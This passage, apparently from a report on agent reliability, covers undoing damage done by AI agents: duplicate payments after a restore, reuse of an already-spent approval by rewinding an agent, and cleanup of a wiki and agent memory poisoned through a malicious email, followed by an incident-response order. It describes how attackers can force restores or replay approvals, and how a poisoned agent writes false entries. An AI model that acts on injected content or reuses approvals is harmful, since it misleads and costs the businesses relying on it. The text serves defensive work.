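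In tests with a simulated bank, all ten restored agents paid twice, while none of the ten that ran without a restore did. An attacker who controls a service the agent uses could deliberately cause the crash that leads to a restore. The researchers also looked at 12 agent frameworks and found none that made sure a tool call takes effect exactly once.

Rolling back an agent can also restore an approval it has already used. For example, a manager approves the deletion of one customer's data, and the agent deletes it. An employee then rewinds the agent to the moment after the approval and directs it to delete a different customer's data. This worked both times the researchers tried it against a server that checked only whether the approval was genuine. A server that kept a list of used approvals refused every attempt.

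Zheng and colleagues propose recording irreversible calls outside the agent and returning the recorded result if a restored agent repeats one, but they have not yet tested this. Until a harness has a similar safeguard, a person should check with the bank before restarting an agent that handles payments. They should also check if the agent never received a reply. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) contrasts retrying blindly, which creates a duplicate, with treating the outcome as unknown until the service provides evidence.

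### Cleaning a poisoned store

A deleted wiki has an obvious remedy, which is to restore the last good copy. A poisoned wiki is harder, because employees have been doing good work on it the whole time. Let *s* be the wiki before the attack, *a* the agent's false edits and *w* everything employees wrote afterwards. The wiki now contains

*w*(*a*(*s*))

Restoring the old copy erases everything written since, but the company wants to remove only the agent's changes and keep its employees' work. At 240 edits a day, restoring the invented company's wiki after two weeks (ten working days) would remove the false entries along with 2,400 good edits.

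Waghmare and Sufi tested this on small text files. An agent changed a file, someone else edited it, and the researchers then tried to undo the agent's change. Restoring the saved file erased the later work in all eight trials. A merge, which compares the versions and removes only the agent's change, kept the later work in the four trials where the two edits were in different paragraphs. In the other four, both edits changed the same line, and the software left the decision to a person. Databases have the same problem. Deleting a table created by an agent also deleted a row someone had since added, and the database then looked exactly as it had at the start.

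The clean-up therefore has to be selective. Suppose the office assistant read a malicious email two weeks ago and has since edited 60 pages.

1. **Find every entry by its author.** Authorship records should list all 60 pages, including those that look harmless. This works only if the assistant has an identity of its own. If it wrote under an employee's account, someone has to separate the two sets of edits by hand.
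2. **Restore each one.** Perhaps 45 of the pages have had no later edits and can go straight back to their earlier versions. On another 12, a merge can remove the assistant's change and keep the rest. For the last three, a person has to choose the wording.
3. **Rebuild the index.** The retrieval software searches stored chunks and vectors, not the pages themselves, so it can go on returning the false text after someone corrects the page. The company has to delete the old chunks and encode the corrected pages again. It should clear any saved answers as well.
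4. **Trace what relied on the false entries.** This means finding the answers, emails, tickets and payments that used them.

Agent memory needs more preparation because many systems repeatedly condense old notes into new ones, and the original wording may be lost. Jarmak recommends keeping an unalterable record of the original sessions so that software can rebuild the memory from it. The rebuild has to leave out the malicious email, or the software may extract the same false memory again.

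For the fourth step, write *x* → *y* if *y* was made using *x*. The items to check after a false entry *e* are

affected(*e*) = { *y* : a chain of arrows leads from *e* to *y* }

In the earlier example, a page with false bank details was used in 700 answers over two weeks. Those answers may have led to 30 emails and two payments. *Always-On Agents* (2026) recommends linking every outside effect to the records that justified it, so that when someone discovers a bad record, they have a limited list of effects to compensate for. Without those links, someone has to search two weeks of mail and payments.

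The list includes answers that retrieved the false page but didn't use the account number. Execution records can help rule these out. According to *From Agent Traces to Trust*, these records can help show whether an error came from retrieved evidence, a tool, memory or later reasoning. The list also misses an employee who read the page and typed the number into a private spreadsheet.

Few researchers have studied this kind of repair. *Always-On Agents* surveyed 435 works on agents with lasting memory and found only 27 with any rollback mechanism. To learn whether its own clean-up works, a company would have to plant a harmless false entry in a test copy of its wiki and see whether it can find everything the entry affected.

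### The order of response

When an agent is doing damage, the order of the response matters nearly as much as its speed:

1. **Stop the agent.** Halt the current task, its sub-agents and any scripts it has started. Pressing "stop" may not hold back actions already on their way to outside services. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) cites a separate system, SoundGate, built to measure and repair exactly that failure.
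2. **Revoke its access.** OpenAI advises companies to stop issuing new credentials, end the affected sessions, pass the revocation on to every connected service, and then verify that access granted earlier no longer works.
3. **Contain what is already in motion.** Pause workflows that use the damaged data, hide suspect entries from all agents and remove forwarding rules. Extend any waiting period after which deleted data disappears, and save the logs before they expire.
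4. **Repair.** Restore deleted data, clean the poisoned entries and compensate for the actions that relied on them.

Containment comes before repair for two reasons. If an administrator corrects the supplier's bank details while the assistant still has its planted memory and its token, the assistant may write the false number back. Some effects also have a deadline. Checking 60 pages may take days, and a payment workflow due on Friday could run before the check is finished, but pausing the workflow takes a minute.

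If a thief is using a stolen token, revocation comes first, because stopping the agent doesn't stop the thief.

The company should try to reverse payments before it corrects page headings, because a bank may still be able to stop a recent transfer. It can't retrieve leaked secrets, but it can make some of them useless by changing the passwords and cancelling the keys. If leaked mail contains personal or commercial information, the company can only tell the people affected, so that they can protect themselves.
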